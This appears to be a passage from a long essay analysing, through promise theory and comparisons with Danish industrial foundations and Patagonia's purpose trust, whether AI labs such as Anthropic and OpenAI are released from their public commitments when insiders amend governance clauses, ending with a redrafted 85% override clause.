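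| An owner works around a guardian | The parent company | The announcement of the deal | The guardian can sue under its agreement with the owner, as the Ben & Jerry's board did without stopping the deal |
| A company gives up benefit status | Its directors and stockholders | A state filing, possibly with no announcement | Stockholders can sue if the company skipped a required vote |

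## How to judge whether a change releases the lab

An amendment, an override, a rewritten policy or pressure from staff can each end a lab's commitment in practice. Whether the lab is then free of the commitment, or has only stopped keeping it, depends on whether the people who made the change had the authority to let it off. The argument that they did not has five steps:

1. Only the promisee, or someone the promisee has authorised, can release a promisor from a promise.
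2. If the labs' commitments to benefit humanity are promises, humanity is the promisee.
3. Humanity has authorised none of the people who can use the labs' amendment and override clauses.
4. Those people therefore cannot release a lab from its promise.
5. When they use a clause, they may end the lab's legal duty, and the lab may stop performing, but its obligation remains.

A lab that voted to drop a commitment would still owe humanity an explanation, and it should still keep whatever part of the promise it can. Similarly, if you promised to drive your friend home every Friday and left without her last week, you owe her an apology for last week and a lift this week.

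### Why only the promisee can release

Philosophers who explain promising in quite different ways accept the first step, or something close to it. Joseph Raz thinks the promisee can waive the duty at any time and for any reason, which he takes as a sign that the duty exists for the promisee's sake. David Owens, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people often want authority over what someone else does "for its own sake", and not just because it helps them plan. On his view, a lab that drops a promise takes a decision away from humanity even if the new policy turns out well. Seana Shiffrin connects promising with the ability to form relationships "under conditions of equal respect". That respect would be hard to maintain if the more powerful party could excuse itself under its own rules.

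T. M. Scanlon starts from the promisee's expectations instead of their authority, but his principle mentions only the promisee's consent. It also has an exception for "special justification". If you promised a friend a lift but stopped to help at a car crash instead, you did the right thing, but she hasn't released you from the promise and you should tell her what happened.

Pruss (2015) describes a possible exception to the first step. A manager promises an employee that she will fire him if he is inexcusably late again for a meeting with upper management, and he is. The promise would have been pointless if the employee could cancel it. Pruss concludes that either this wasn't a promise or a promisee can't always release the promisor. Even if the second is true, it doesn't help the labs, because taking the power of release away from one promisee doesn't give it to stockholders or anyone else.

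A more serious difficulty is that humanity can't act as one person, so it can't use the authority the argument gives it. James Taylor similarly objects to theories like Owens's because a dead or absent promisee can't exercise power over anyone. Yet many people think a promise to a dying friend still binds after the friend's death, when nobody is left to cancel it. Hallie Liberto argues that an obligation can begin before the promisee takes up the promise, even if nobody has yet specified who the promisee is. If she is right, a lab's promisees might include people who haven't yet heard of its promise or haven't yet been born.

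Anthropic's account of the Trust supports the third step. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that customers, workers and suppliers can negotiate terms with a company, but the general public doesn't "directly contract with a corporation" and so can't charge it for the costs it imposes. Anthropic gave this as a reason for creating the Trust, but it is also a reason to doubt that the public agreed to the Trust's amendment clause.

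### "The clause was part of the promise"

A lab can reply that its promise was conditional from the start. If you tell a friend you'll drive her home unless your manager keeps you late, and your manager does, you haven't broken your word. Anthropic announced the stockholder override together with the Trust, so it could say that it promised only a Trust that stockholders could change.

This reply works only if people knew about the condition when the lab made the promise. Anyone who read the 2023 announcement knew that a large enough group of stockholders could act without the trustees, but not how large the group had to be. Outsiders learned the thresholds about a year later from *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. They couldn't check the trust agreement for other terms until Anthropic published it in October 2026. Earlier that month, loops had urged Anthropic to publish it, arguing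 that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable models.

Delaware law gives a company the power to amend its purpose. Anyone can read that law, but few people who hear a company describe its mission think of §242. On Scanlon's theory, the promise depends on the expectations the lab deliberately created. If its public statements gave people an unconditional assurance, a clause in a certificate filed in Delaware does little to qualify it.

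It also matters who controls the condition. A promise that the promisor may cancel at will, such as "I'll drive you home on Friday if I feel like it," is illusory because it leaves the speaker as free as before. Thomas Hobbes made a similar point about promises to oneself, writing that whoever can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". American courts generally refuse to enforce illusory promises as contracts, but even a modest limit on the promisor's freedom, such as a duty to give notice first, can keep a promise from being illusory.

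OpenAI's managers can apparently change the Charter by editing a web page. If the Charter's promises were made on the unstated condition that managers could do this, those promises barely bound OpenAI. Anthropic's purpose is better protected, since the board and the stockholders must both agree to amend it. But a company makes its most important decisions through its board and stockholders, so if they agree to an amendment, Anthropic is still releasing itself from its own commitment.

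A supermajority requirement makes a commitment harder to cancel, but it doesn't give an outsider the power to block the cancellation. The 85% threshold protected the Trust only if enough of the company's stockholders opposed a change. OpenAI's memorandum with California does give an outsider that power, because OpenAI needs the state's written consent to end it.

A lab that relies on this reply must also accept that it promised only to pursue its mission until its own board and stockholders decided otherwise. That promise has some value, because the lab must pursue the mission until they vote and must follow the correct procedure. But it is much weaker than what most people would expect from a company that says it exists to benefit humanity.

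### "Someone agreed on the public's behalf"

Humanity can't vote on a certificate of incorporation, but trustees or state officials might act on its behalf. Their claim to represent humanity depends on who appoints them, whom they answer to and whether the public can remove them.

| Who agrees to the change | Who appoints them | Whom they answer to | Whether the public can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
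| Anthropic's trustees | The serving trustees; the company's board chose the first five | One another, and the company and long-term stockholders who can enforce the trust agreement | No |
| Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit | The serving directors | The attorneys general, under charity law | No |
| Anthropic's co-founders, through Class F | Nobody | One another, as members of Founder LLC | No |
| The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Voters in their own states | Those voters, and the courts | Only those voters can, at an election |

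The founders have the weakest claim to represent the public. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters report, a founder can lose their place in Founder LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". A founder who lost interest in the public benefit could stay unless that counts as "cause".

Anthropic's trustees are in a better position because they have no financial stake in the company and must consider the interests of people it affects. But acting for someone's benefit is different from having their authority. A guardian who looks after a child's savings can demand repayment from someone who borrowed them. If the guardian is the borrower, forgiving the debt would be an abuse of the position. When Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic described the Trust as working to "hold Anthropic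 to its mission". Enforcing a promise in this way doesn't imply a power to waive it. Morley and colleagues compare how trustees choose their successors to how a hospital's directors choose theirs, and nobody thinks those directors can forgive what the hospital owes its patients.

Some philosophers allow a promisor to stand in for the promisee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Albrecht on which parents who promise their young child a good education can accept the promise on the child's behalf, because they are already responsible for the child. OpenAI might claim a similar responsibility, since its Charter declares a fiduciary duty to humanity. But accepting the promise gives the child something that cancelling it would take away, and parents who cancelled it to save money would have an obvious conflict of interest.

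The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit face such a conflict because most of them also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The attorneys general have the best claim of the four. They are elected, they don't own the labs, and the law gives them the job of representing a charity's beneficiaries. Arguably, no better representative exists, since there is no world government and people normally act together through the states they live in. This is a good argument for letting the attorneys general enforce the promise, but a less convincing one for letting them cancel it, because enforcement protects people who had no vote, while cancellation can take something from them without their agreement. At most, the two attorneys general could release OpenAI on behalf of the residents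 of their own states.

### "Humanity would want the flexibility"

Fixed terms can fail badly. If a lab had promised in 2015 to publish every model it built, it might now have to release systems that can find and exploit unknown software flaws. Few people would want it to keep that promise. Anthropic wrote of the Trust that "we are empiricists and want to see how it works", and said it wasn't yet ready to recommend the structure to others. If humanity could be asked, it might well tell the labs to correct their mistakes.

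This would be hypothetical consent, a prediction of what someone would agree to if asked, whereas consent is something a person actually gives. Suppose your friend is on a plane when you learn that the road to her house is flooded. You can't reach her, but you are certain she would tell you not to set out. You have an excellent reason to stay at home, but she hasn't released you, so you should ring her when she lands and help her find another way home.

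Hypothetical consent is persuasive in this case because you couldn't ask her, you couldn't wait, and you knew what she would want in exactly this situation. The labs rarely meet all three conditions. A new safety policy or share structure takes months to prepare, so although the labs can't ask everyone on Earth, they have time to ask some of the people affected.

They also can't assume that everyone would give the same answer. KSL reported Anthropic's warning that AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. A cancer patient might accept much more risk for faster progress than a healthy person with young children would. A lab would be predicting the consent of both, and of people who will live with the results long after those two have died.

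People who want flexibility in general might still object to a particular change or to the people making it. They can want a safety rule to be revisable, but not by someone who would profit from the revision. The need for flexibility is a reason to have some way to change a commitment, but no special reason to give that power to a company's founders or investors.

Raz thinks a promise gives the promisor a reason to keep it and also a reason to disregard most ordinary considerations against keeping it. If you promised your friend a lift, you should disregard the fact that you have since found something more useful to do with the evening. A lab that has thought of a better strategy should often disregard that too, but it should not disregard the risk of a catastrophe. If it could prevent one only by breaking its promise, it might be justified in breaking it, but would still need to explain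 why.

### "It was only ever an aim"

This is the most convincing reply for the mission sentences, which look more like aims than promises. Owens thinks a promisor must communicate an intention to take on an obligation, and a company that states its purpose in a certificate of incorporation doesn't clearly do that.

Whether a lab's statement is a promise or only an aim has to be judged one sentence at a time. OpenAI wrote "we commit" when it described how it would help a rival close to building AGI. Until February 2026, Anthropic described itself as committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Each statement was about the company's own conduct, and the company presented it as binding on itself. If these were only aims, a lab could hardly make a promise at all.

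The Trust falls somewhere between the two. Anthropic called it an experiment, which is not a promise to continue it forever. But Anthropic also wrote in the same announcement that the structure had to be "resilient to end runs while the stakes are high", so readers could reasonably expect Anthropic not to abandon the Trust just because it became inconvenient.

Elinor Mason argues that breaking a promise does the same harm as lying or otherwise deceiving someone. A lab that attracted staff and customers with a mission it never intended to keep would have wronged them, even if it promised nothing. An honest change of mind is different, provided the lab doesn't let people go on relying on the old aim. We can seldom tell what executives intended years ago, so the best available evidence is often how openly they announce a change.

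The mission might also be a vow, which can bind a person even though it isn't owed to anyone. Alida Liberman argues that some vows can't be revoked. If a lab's mission were a vow of this kind, no promisee could release the lab from it. The lab could then deny that it had broken a promise, but its commitment would be harder to end than a promise.

### The decision procedure

These questions sort a change into one of five results. They apply to one commitment at a time, because a single vote can affect several commitments differently.

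1. **Did the lab promise anything?** Use the words it used at the time. If it only stated an aim, stop, because there is nothing to release or breach.
2. **Does the change affect what the lab promised, or only how the lab will do it?** If it affects only the method, the result is a change of means only.
3. **Did the promisee, or someone the promisee authorised, agree?** If so, the result is release.
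4. **Did the promise include a condition that covers the change?** If the condition was public when the lab made the promise, and the lab can't meet it at will, the result is use of a reserved condition.
5. **Does the lab maintain that it is still keeping the promise, but give the words a new meaning?** If so, the result is reinterpretation.
6. **Is the answer to questions 3 to 5 no?** Then the result is breach.

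The promised lift shows how the results differ.

| Result | Example | What happens to the obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Your friend says she would rather walk | It ends |
| Use of a reserved condition | You promised a lift unless your car was being repaired, and it is | It ends on the terms you both knew |
| Change of means only | You drive her home in your sister's car | You have kept it |
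| Reinterpretation | You leave her at the station and say that this counts as taking her home | It continues in its original sense |
| Breach | You leave without her | It continues as far as you can still keep it, and you owe her an explanation |

Reinterpreting a promise is easy to confuse with changing how the lab keeps it. One test is whether the lab now treats as permitted something that the people who first heard the promise could have objected to at the time. For example, a friend you promised to pick up at the station can object if you leave her there, but she doesn't mind whose car you drive.

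A lab can also abandon a promise before it is due. If you promise to drive a friend on Friday and tell her on Tuesday that you won't, you haven't yet failed to drive her, but she has lost your assurance. The procedure treats this as a breach, although you can still put it right by Friday.

### Five changes at Anthropic and OpenAI

This table gives the most plausible result for each change and the main argument that would alter it. If the lab never made a promise, none of the five results applies.

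| Change | Most plausible result | What would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic rewords its purpose | Reinterpretation, if the old wording was a promise | If it was only an aim, there was nothing to breach |
| Stockholders vote to end the Trust | Use of a reserved condition, if the override is close to the one announced in 2023 | If the condition was too vague or too much under Anthropic's control, breach |
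| Anthropic issues the Class F share | Change of means only | If the same restructuring reduced the Trust's power to elect a majority, reinterpretation of that commitment |
| The attorneys general accept OpenAI's restructuring | No release; breach of any earlier promise that OpenAI dropped | If they can waive the promise for the public and did so, release |
| Anthropic weakens its safety policy | Breach of the commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards | If the power to revise the policy covered that commitment, use of a reserved condition |

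**The rewording of Anthropic's purpose.** The two versions that Willison compared both commit Anthropic to "responsibly develop and maintain" advanced AI, but they differ in how they describe the good it should do. A product that made social life worse for a generation but sped up medical research for centuries would be hard to defend as a "social" improvement of humanity under the 2021 wording, and easier to defend as a long-term benefit under the other. The rewording therefore changes the goal, not just the means.

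It is still hard to find anyone the change wronged. The old certificate was available from Delaware, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its wording to reassure the public, and it was already using the new wording when it announced the Trust in 2023. Most people who have relied on the purpose relied on the later version, so Anthropic broke no promise to them by adopting it.

**A vote to end the Trust.** The best reason to treat use of the override as a reserved condition is that Anthropic told the public about it in advance. The public also had some notice of its two purposes, correcting design mistakes and protecting stockholders. A vote to replace trustees who had stopped doing their work would fit both. Ending the Trust because its directors had delayed a profitable but dangerous model would fit only the second. Anthropic's lawyers described that purpose, so people who had read only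 the company's announcement could fairly complain.

Who can vote on an override also matters. In 2023 an override needed broad support from founders and investors. If the Class F share now counts towards the threshold, the promisor's founders can veto an override and supply most of the votes for it. A promisor who rewrites a condition after making the promise can't claim that the promise always included the new version. The more the current clause differs from the 2023 version, the closer a vote to end the Trust would come to a breach.

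Anthropic could end the Trust without ending its commitment to humanity's long-term benefit. If it replaced the Trust with an equally strong safeguard, it would have changed how it pursues that commitment. If it left only the founders or investors in charge, people would have to judge from its later conduct whether it still kept the commitment.

**Class F.** The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, so Class F can't have been a condition of the original promise. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have promised that the founders would never have extra votes, and it presents their control as a way to protect the mission. In its draft filing, according to Ya Libnan, Anthropic warned that the structure could lead to decisions against stockholders' financial interests. It also said it had chosen not to develop some commercially attractive products,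 such as image and video generators, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. Those choices are some evidence of what the founders want, but Anthropic made them before the founders had extra votes, so they don't show that the founders needed Class F to get it.

The Information reported that Anthropic was asking existing stockholders to approve the new structure, which put their own share of the vote at stake. By agreeing, they could release Anthropic from anything it owed them about that share, but not from anything it owed the public.

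The rule on the Trust's fourth board seat is more troubling than Class F. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that "the Trust will elect a majority of the board within 4 years". Its 2026 prospectus still described the Trust as "generally" having the authority to elect a majority, but one of the four appointments needs the nominating committee's consent. If that requirement was new, Anthropic reinterpreted its commitment so that, for the fourth seat, electing a director means proposing someone the committee can refuse.

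**The attorneys general's approval.** OpenAI kept its mission sentence, but it abolished the profit caps and stopped putting the mission first on every question. If its earlier statements on these matters were promises, the attorneys general could have released OpenAI from them only with humanity's authority, and the documents suggest that they did not try to. A statement of no objection is like an assurance that they won't sue, which doesn't cancel a promise. California also expressly kept all its rights.

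The result would be different for the promises in the memorandum, because the State of California is a party to it. Jesse Fried told Fortune that OpenAI might ask California to drop one of the conditions. If California agreed, it would release OpenAI from that promise. People elsewhere might still object that the state had given up a protection they relied on, but OpenAI would not have broken its agreement.

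**A weakened safety policy.** Anthropic reserved the right to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy, but people could hardly read this as permission to drop the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, which Anthropic said in 2024 it was maintaining. Anthropic's board also controlled revisions. If it could revise anything in the policy, the commitment was close to illusory, and Anthropic should not have presented it as a limit on what it would do.

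Anthropic therefore most plausibly breached its assurance, even if it has never trained a model that the old rule would have stopped. The breach may have been justified if Anthropic is right that a pause by careful developers could make the world less safe. But Anthropic withdrew the assurance when, by its own account, the situation that would have excused the breach had not yet arisen.

OpenAI's handling of its rule to halt development at the "Critical" level looks more like reinterpretation. The company left the rule in place, continued some of the work on Astra, and decided for itself which security measures were enough.

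On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would pace its work, which may create a similar problem. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that most of the measures would have to apply across the industry. If Amodei's statement was a promise, Anthropic can use its rivals' behaviour as a reserved condition only if the people he was reassuring knew that the promise depended on it.

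## How to write a change clause the public could accept

Most of the people who should benefit from an AI lab's mission will never vote on its documents. They can still reasonably want an amendment clause that stops insiders from dropping the mission when it becomes expensive and lets somebody correct it if it turns out to do harm. Such a clause doesn't replace their consent, but it is fairer than letting insiders change the mission by their own vote.

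A lab needs to be able to update its commitments, but the power to update them is also the power to abandon them. Suppose a lab promises never to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. If better algorithms later make small models just as dangerous, a lab that can't change the limit is stuck with a rule that protects nobody. But if the lab's managers can change the limit, they are most likely to do so when a larger model would be very profitable, which may be when the limit matters most. Philea (2026), an association of European philanthropic organisations, describes the same problem in foundations that own companies, where too rigid a purpose can make the foundation economically ineffective and too flexible a purpose lets the mission drift.

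The people who guard a mission can also guard it badly. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) sets out the standard economic case against foundations that control companies, which is that their directors get no share of the profits, choose their own successors and face no threat of a takeover, so nobody has a strong incentive to correct them. Thomsen's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* favours this kind of ownership but accepts that foundation boards can lack transparency and oversight.

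Stockholders can use an override against good trustees as well as bad ones. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a template for legislators, treats removing people and changing the purpose as separate problems. Board members must resign if they are clearly unfit or deliberately ignore the foundation's charter, and a public authority can dismiss those who refuse to go. Removing them doesn't change the purpose. The authority may only check that the foundation follows the law and its charter, so it can't dismiss board members for a business decision it dislikes.

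### Cy-près and votes that need no reason

Under cy-près, a long-established doctrine in charity law, a court can alter a charitable purpose that has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. The name comes from the Norman French for "as near as possible". Traditionally, the court also asks whether the donor had a broader charitable aim than the one stated in the document. It then chooses a new purpose as close to the old one as it can.

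Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, left money to campaign against slavery and to help people who had escaped from it. By the time a Massachusetts court decided *Jackson v. Phillips* in 1867, slavery had ended in the United States. The court redirected the money to help formerly enslaved people rather than letting the trustees pick any good cause.

Courts can be strict about what counts as failure. Beryl Buck left a fortune to charity in Marin County, a rich area near San Francisco, and it grew far larger than expected. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, wanted to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. A California court refused to allow this in 1986, because the money could still do good in Marin even if it could do more elsewhere.

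Stockholders who can end a trust with 85% of the votes don't have to give a reason or show that anything has failed, and they can replace the trust with something quite different or with nothing. If the trust stops a lab from releasing a dangerous model, a court applying cy-près would leave the trust in place because it is working, but the stockholders might end it because it blocked the release.

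Cy-près applies to charities, so it doesn't cover the purpose of a company like Anthropic. But a lab could write a similar test into its trust agreement. The main drawback is that a strict test keeps outdated rules in place until they have clearly failed, which could be a long wait in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

### Official consent in Denmark

Industrial foundations control some of Denmark's largest companies, including Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. These foundations have no owners, and their main goal is usually to preserve a company. Their directors could rewrite a foundation's purpose if Danish law didn't stop them.

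The Danish act on enterprise foundations (Retsinformation, 2025) requires outside consent for every change to a foundation's charter. The board proposes the change, and the foundation authority decides whether to permit it. This authority is normally the Danish Business Authority, which also reviews the registration of new enterprise foundations (Philea, *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe*, 2024). If the change affects the foundation's purpose or how it gives money away, the Department of Civil Affairs must also consent. These rules apply even if the charter says the board can amend it alone (§89).

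The foundation authority can also require a change that the board hasn't proposed, if a provision is unworkable or has proved "clearly unsuitable" (§90). It must first negotiate with the board and get the department's consent. The "clearly unsuitable" test seems looser than the one the California court applied to Beryl Buck's money, so Danish officials could probably correct some purposes that can still be carried out.

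The act also restricts indirect ways of changing a foundation's purpose. One foundation can merge into another only if their purposes are related. The merger must also serve the old purpose substantially better, unless that purpose has become inappropriate or hard to achieve. The authority has to approve the merger, and the board needs the authority's consent for any unusual transaction that might make the charter impossible to follow. The founders of the fictional Larkfield removed its purpose by converting the company, but doing something similar with a Danish foundation would have been much harder.

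The European Law Institute's model law has a similar rule. According to Philea's summary, it allows amendments needed to adjust to "significantly changed circumstances" if an authority approves them. Founders can keep limited rights to amend or veto, but only for a defined period.

The value of official consent depends on the officials who give it. They would need to understand the technology, and their government might have interests of its own. For example, a government that wanted a lab's models for its army might readily approve a weaker mission.

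An official who represents a charity's beneficiaries may also want to please voters. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop a charitable trust from selling the chocolate maker Hershey. The trust's beneficiaries were the children at a school, but much of the opposition to the sale came from local people worried about jobs. The attorney general may still have been right to intervene.

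### Veto shares and the Patagonia Purpose Trust

A veto share lets an outside body block certain changes without running the company. In 2018 the owners of Ecosia, a German search engine that uses its profits to plant trees, gave such a share to the Purpose Foundation. The foundation has about 1% of the votes but can block a sale or a change to the rules that stop owners from taking profits out of the company.

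A veto share is simple and leaves the company's managers in charge of ordinary decisions. But its holder can't repair a purpose that has become harmful, and the protection depends on who controls the holder. OpenAI's Class N stock, for example, gives the nonprofit a veto over changes to the mission, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

In 2022 the Chouinard family put all the voting stock of the clothing company Patagonia, 2% of the company, into the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit, received the other 98%, which is nonvoting stock, and gets the profits that Patagonia doesn't reinvest. In *Earth is now our only shareholder*, Chouinard (2022) explained that the trust has the right to approve Patagonia's directors and any change to its charter, which includes its stated purpose and its commitment to donate 1% of sales to environmental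 groups.

Patagonia was already a benefit corporation, but its chairman, Charles Conn, explained in *I want to live in a world where companies say what they are about* that holders of two thirds of the voting shares can end that status. The terms of Patagonia's trust can change only if every member of the trust's board agrees.

Requiring a unanimous vote is safer than requiring 85%, provided that the board's members are independent of one another. Fortune (2022) objected that the Chouinard family had kept strong control of Patagonia and was really giving away the profits. Chouinard says the family elects and oversees the trust's leadership. If one family chooses everyone who has to agree, a unanimous vote may not be much harder to get than a majority.

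Oregon's law on "stewardship trusts" spreads this power more widely. *Patagonia, Purpose Trusts, and Stewardship Trusts* (Groff and Gary, 2023) describes a committee that can include employees, non-voting shareholders and members of the community. Changing the trust requires either the unanimous agreement of the committee and separate enforcers or a court case, which is useful if one person blocks a necessary change for a bad reason. Groff and Gary also recommend a purpose broad enough to allow innovation, which reduces the need for amendments but makes breaches harder to prove.

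### An enforcer who can sue

Because nobody could enforce trusts without beneficiaries, courts historically refused to uphold them unless the trustee was willing to carry out the purpose, according to Business Law Today (2019). Many places have since changed the law, but a commentary on JD Supra still expresses doubt that an arrangement can be a true trust if nobody has standing to enforce it.

Naming an enforcer largely answers this objection. Patagonia's trust has an independent "Protector" with the power to monitor and enforce its purpose, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Patagonia reinvents itself again*. PAM Insight's *Patagonia puts purpose trusts in the spotlight* says that the Cayman Islands, Guernsey and Jersey require an enforcer, while Bermuda makes one optional.

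An enforcer needs money for lawyers and access to information, and shouldn't have to rely on the lab's goodwill for either. A lab can reduce the risk of too many lawsuits by letting the enforcer sue only over breaches of the trust's terms, not over business strategy. Choosing someone to speak for humanity is harder. If the lab chooses, the enforcer may be reluctant to sue it, and if a government chooses, that government will represent only its own citizens.

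### Publication, notice and delay

Publishing the whole trust agreement does a lab little harm. A writer for Fifty by Fifty (2022) wanted to know how Patagonia's trustees could adapt to changes in the market, but had to ask readers for a copy of the trust documents. A summary can leave out the detail that matters most, as Anthropic's did when it mentioned a supermajority but not the percentage. A lab may have good reasons to keep security measures or customers' contracts secret, but those reasons seldom apply to an amendment clause.

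Advance notice gives journalists, employees and state officials time to respond before a change takes effect. Requiring a second vote after a delay makes it harder to push through a change during a brief panic about money. Similarly, Sweden's parliament can normally amend the constitution only by voting twice, with a general election in between.

A waiting period is a disadvantage when a lab needs to fix a dangerous mistake quickly, so a clause could let the lab tighten a safety rule at once and require a wait only before loosening one. Notice also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a change. If people learn six months early that a lab will drop its mission, they can object, but they can't block the change unless they can sue or vote.

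### Rules that only allow strengthening

A lab could also promise to change a commitment only to make it stronger. British law has a one-way rule like this for community interest companies, businesses that must use their assets for a community's benefit. They can become charities but not ordinary companies.

A rule that allows only strengthening changes works well when everyone agrees on what counts as stronger, such as raising the required number of independent directors from four to five. It works less well for a mission, because one change can help some people and harm others. Suppose a lab adds six months of safety tests before every release. This protects people from dangerous models, but it could also delay a model that finds new medicines or defends hospitals against hackers. Somebody would still have to decide whether the commitment had become stronger, and a mistaken rule could become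 permanent.

### Asking a randomly chosen assembly

A lab can't consult everyone on Earth, but it could ask a group chosen by lottery. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 randomly chosen members and a chair, recommended in 2017 that the country change its constitutional ban on abortion. Voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people from around the world, also chosen by lottery, to discuss climate change.

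Choosing a citizens' assembly by lottery makes it difficult for a lab to fill it with supporters, and members have time to hear from experts. But whoever organises the meetings can influence the result by choosing the experts and the question. The Irish assembly only gave advice, and the whole electorate decided in a referendum. No worldwide referendum could confirm what an assembly on AI recommended, and a hundred people can't release a lab from its mission on behalf of billions who never chose them. Their advice would still be useful to a court or enforcer assessing how a change might affect people outside the company.

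### How long such arrangements last

The best long-term evidence comes from Denmark. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) followed 394 foundation-owned firms from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with around 50,000 others. It estimated that 30% of foundation-owned firms survive for more than 40 years, against 10% of other firms.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because founders often set up a foundation only after the company has done well for decades, so companies that failed early never had the chance to become foundation-owned. The researchers therefore also compared firms that had reached age 30. By age 60, about 30% of the foundation-owned firms had disappeared, compared with 80% of the others. This doesn't prove that foundations keep companies alive, since founders may set up foundations for companies that were already likely to last.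 After accounting for size and profits, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in closures and takeovers between foundation-owned and family-owned firms.

More importantly, Thomsen and colleagues measured whether companies survived, not whether they kept their purpose. Survival and purpose are nearly the same for a foundation that exists to preserve a company. But an AI lab could stay in business long after abandoning its mission, and keeping to the mission might require it to give up its most profitable product.

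Foundation ownership doesn't seem to hurt companies' financial performance much. In Schröder and Thomsen's study of 296 listed firms from 2001 to 2020, foundation-owned firms performed at least as well as matched firms of similar size in the same industry. In a separate comparison, privately held foundation-owned firms invested more and were more profitable than listed ones, which may mean that outside stockholders weaken the benefits of a patient owner.

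Thomsen worked on both studies and on the European Law Institute's model law. Several foundations that own companies, including the Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg foundations, helped fund the 2025 study and the model law. These connections don't justify dismissing the findings, but similar results from researchers without them would be useful. The Patagonia trust dates only from 2022, so it offers little evidence of how long such trusts last.

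### Redrafting an 85% clause

Here is a simple override clause of the kind a lab might put in a trust agreement:

> Holders of 85% of the votes may amend or end this agreement. They do not need the trustees' consent.

The following version adds three safeguards, and a last sentence to stop people from getting around them:

> 1. Holders of 85% of the votes may propose to amend or end this agreement. The company must publish the whole agreement, the proposal and the reasons for it. The holders must approve the proposal again at least 180 days later.
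> 2. The change takes effect only if a court finds that the existing terms are unlawful, unworkable or clearly harmful to the trust's purpose, and that the new terms stay as close to that purpose as possible.
> 3. An enforcer not chosen by the company, its stockholders or the trustees may oppose the change in court and sue over any breach of this agreement. The company must pay the enforcer's reasonable costs.
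>
> These rules also apply to changes to this clause, and to any merger, conversion or sale that would have the same effect.

Without the last sentence, stockholders could use their 85% to delete the safeguards and then end the trust. A Delaware lawyer would need to confirm that the state's Court of Chancery would accept the role the second paragraph gives it. If it wouldn't, the clause could give the decision to an independent panel.

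| Objection to the original clause | How the redraft responds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders may learn of a change too late | Publication and a 180-day wait | They still have no vote |
| Stockholders can end the trust for doing its job | The court has to find that its terms have failed | Judges may misunderstand the technology or disagree about what is harmful |
| Nobody can sue for the public | The enforcer can | Somebody has to choose the enforcer, and no one can do so for all of humanity |
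| Humanity never agreed to the clause | It doesn't | A change that the court allows may be reasonable, but humanity still hasn't released the lab |

The redraft also has a drawback, because stockholders can no longer replace lazy or quarrelsome trustees with a single vote. Delaware courts can remove unfit trustees, but a lawsuit takes time and mediocrity may not be grounds for removal. A lab could address this by adding fixed terms and a separate procedure for removing trustees, as long as stockholders didn't choose the replacements.

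Suppose Larkfield adopts the redraft in place of its two-thirds clause, and the trust's directors then block a profitable model because it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under the original 85% clause, the founders and five eighths of the investors could have ended the trust immediately. Under the redraft, they would have to publish their reasons, wait six months, vote again and persuade a court that the trust has failed. They would probably lose in court, because the trust has just done what it was set up to do.

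Larkfield's founders could still wait for the trust's share to expire in 2031, because the redraft covers amendments, mergers, conversions and sales but not expiry. To prevent this, Larkfield would also have to remove the expiry date from its certificate.
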